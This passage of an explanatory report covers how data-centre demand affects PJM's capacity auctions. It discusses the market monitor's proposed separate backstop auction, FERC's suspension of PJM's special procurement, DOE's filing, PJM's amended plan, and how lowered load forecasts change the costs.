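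Joseph Bowring, the head of Monitoring Analytics, said the companies could not keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). If Microsoft buys capacity in the main auction, it pays the same price as everyone else, but its demand raises that price. If it contracts with an existing plant instead, less capacity is left for other customers. A company could avoid raising the price by opening enough new plants at the same time as its data centre, but slow construction makes this difficult.

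Bowring wants PJM to remove data centres from the main auction. Under Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026), data centres without their own new supply would buy capacity in a separate auction, on 15-year contracts. Households would keep the benefit of older, cheaper plants, while data centres would pay for expensive new ones. Data-centre owners could call this discriminatory, and FERC raised the same objection when it rejected most of PJM's connection plan in October.

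### The delayed special auction and DOE's filing

PJM's own plan keeps data centres in the main auction and adds a one-off purchase to cover the shortfall. PJM had intended to accept offers from 30 September 2026, but on 29 September FERC suspended the plan for five months, mainly over how PJM would divide the cost. FERC's chairman called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

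In an early October filing, DOE supported FERC's request for changes. It asked for accurate information about demand and said that large users should be able to "build, bring, or buy" their capacity (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). It also wanted PJM to be able to track whether each project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (quoted in Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026).

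Tracking who caused each purchase matters because the contracts could outlast the projects they are meant to serve. If PJM bought 500 megawatts for a planned data centre at $555 per megawatt-day, the purchase would cost $101 million a year, or $1.5 billion over 15 years. If the developer then cancelled and nobody could identify who caused the purchase, other customers would probably pay. Tracking alone would not recover the money, so PJM or the utility would also need a contract or deposit from the developer.

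PJM filed an amended plan on 29 October. Under the plan, PJM would accept offers from 1 to 28 March 2027 and publish the results on 10 May (PJM, 2026). Contracts could last up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555. PJM would divide the cost among areas according to how much their large customers' demand is due to grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29. PJM did not mention continuous tracking of projects when it announced the changes.

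PJM would charge utilities and other electricity suppliers, not data centres. State regulators would have to ensure that the suppliers passed the cost on to the right customers. When PJM filed the original plan, it acknowledged that the plan's success depended on this (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Virginia's regulator took a step in this direction in November 2025, when it created a separate rate class for Dominion's customers of 25 megawatts or more. These customers will have to pay for most of the capacity they request even if they do not use it.

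The auction may be much smaller than planned. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need only 630 megawatts, down from about 6,800 (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the maximum average price, that would cut the annual cost from about $1.4 billion to $128 million. A smaller auction would also avoid 15-year commitments to plants the region might not need, but it would provide very little new supply if demand later recovered.

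The change in forecasts strengthened the case for revising the main auction too. In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the 2029/30 auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM opened bidding on 9 December anyway and plans to publish the results on 22 December (PJM 2026).

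Modestly lower forecasts may not bring the price down. With a shortfall of 630 megawatts in the 2028/29 auction, the demand curve would still have set a price of about $490, well above the cap. The price would have fallen below $325 only if supply had exceeded the requirement by about one per cent.
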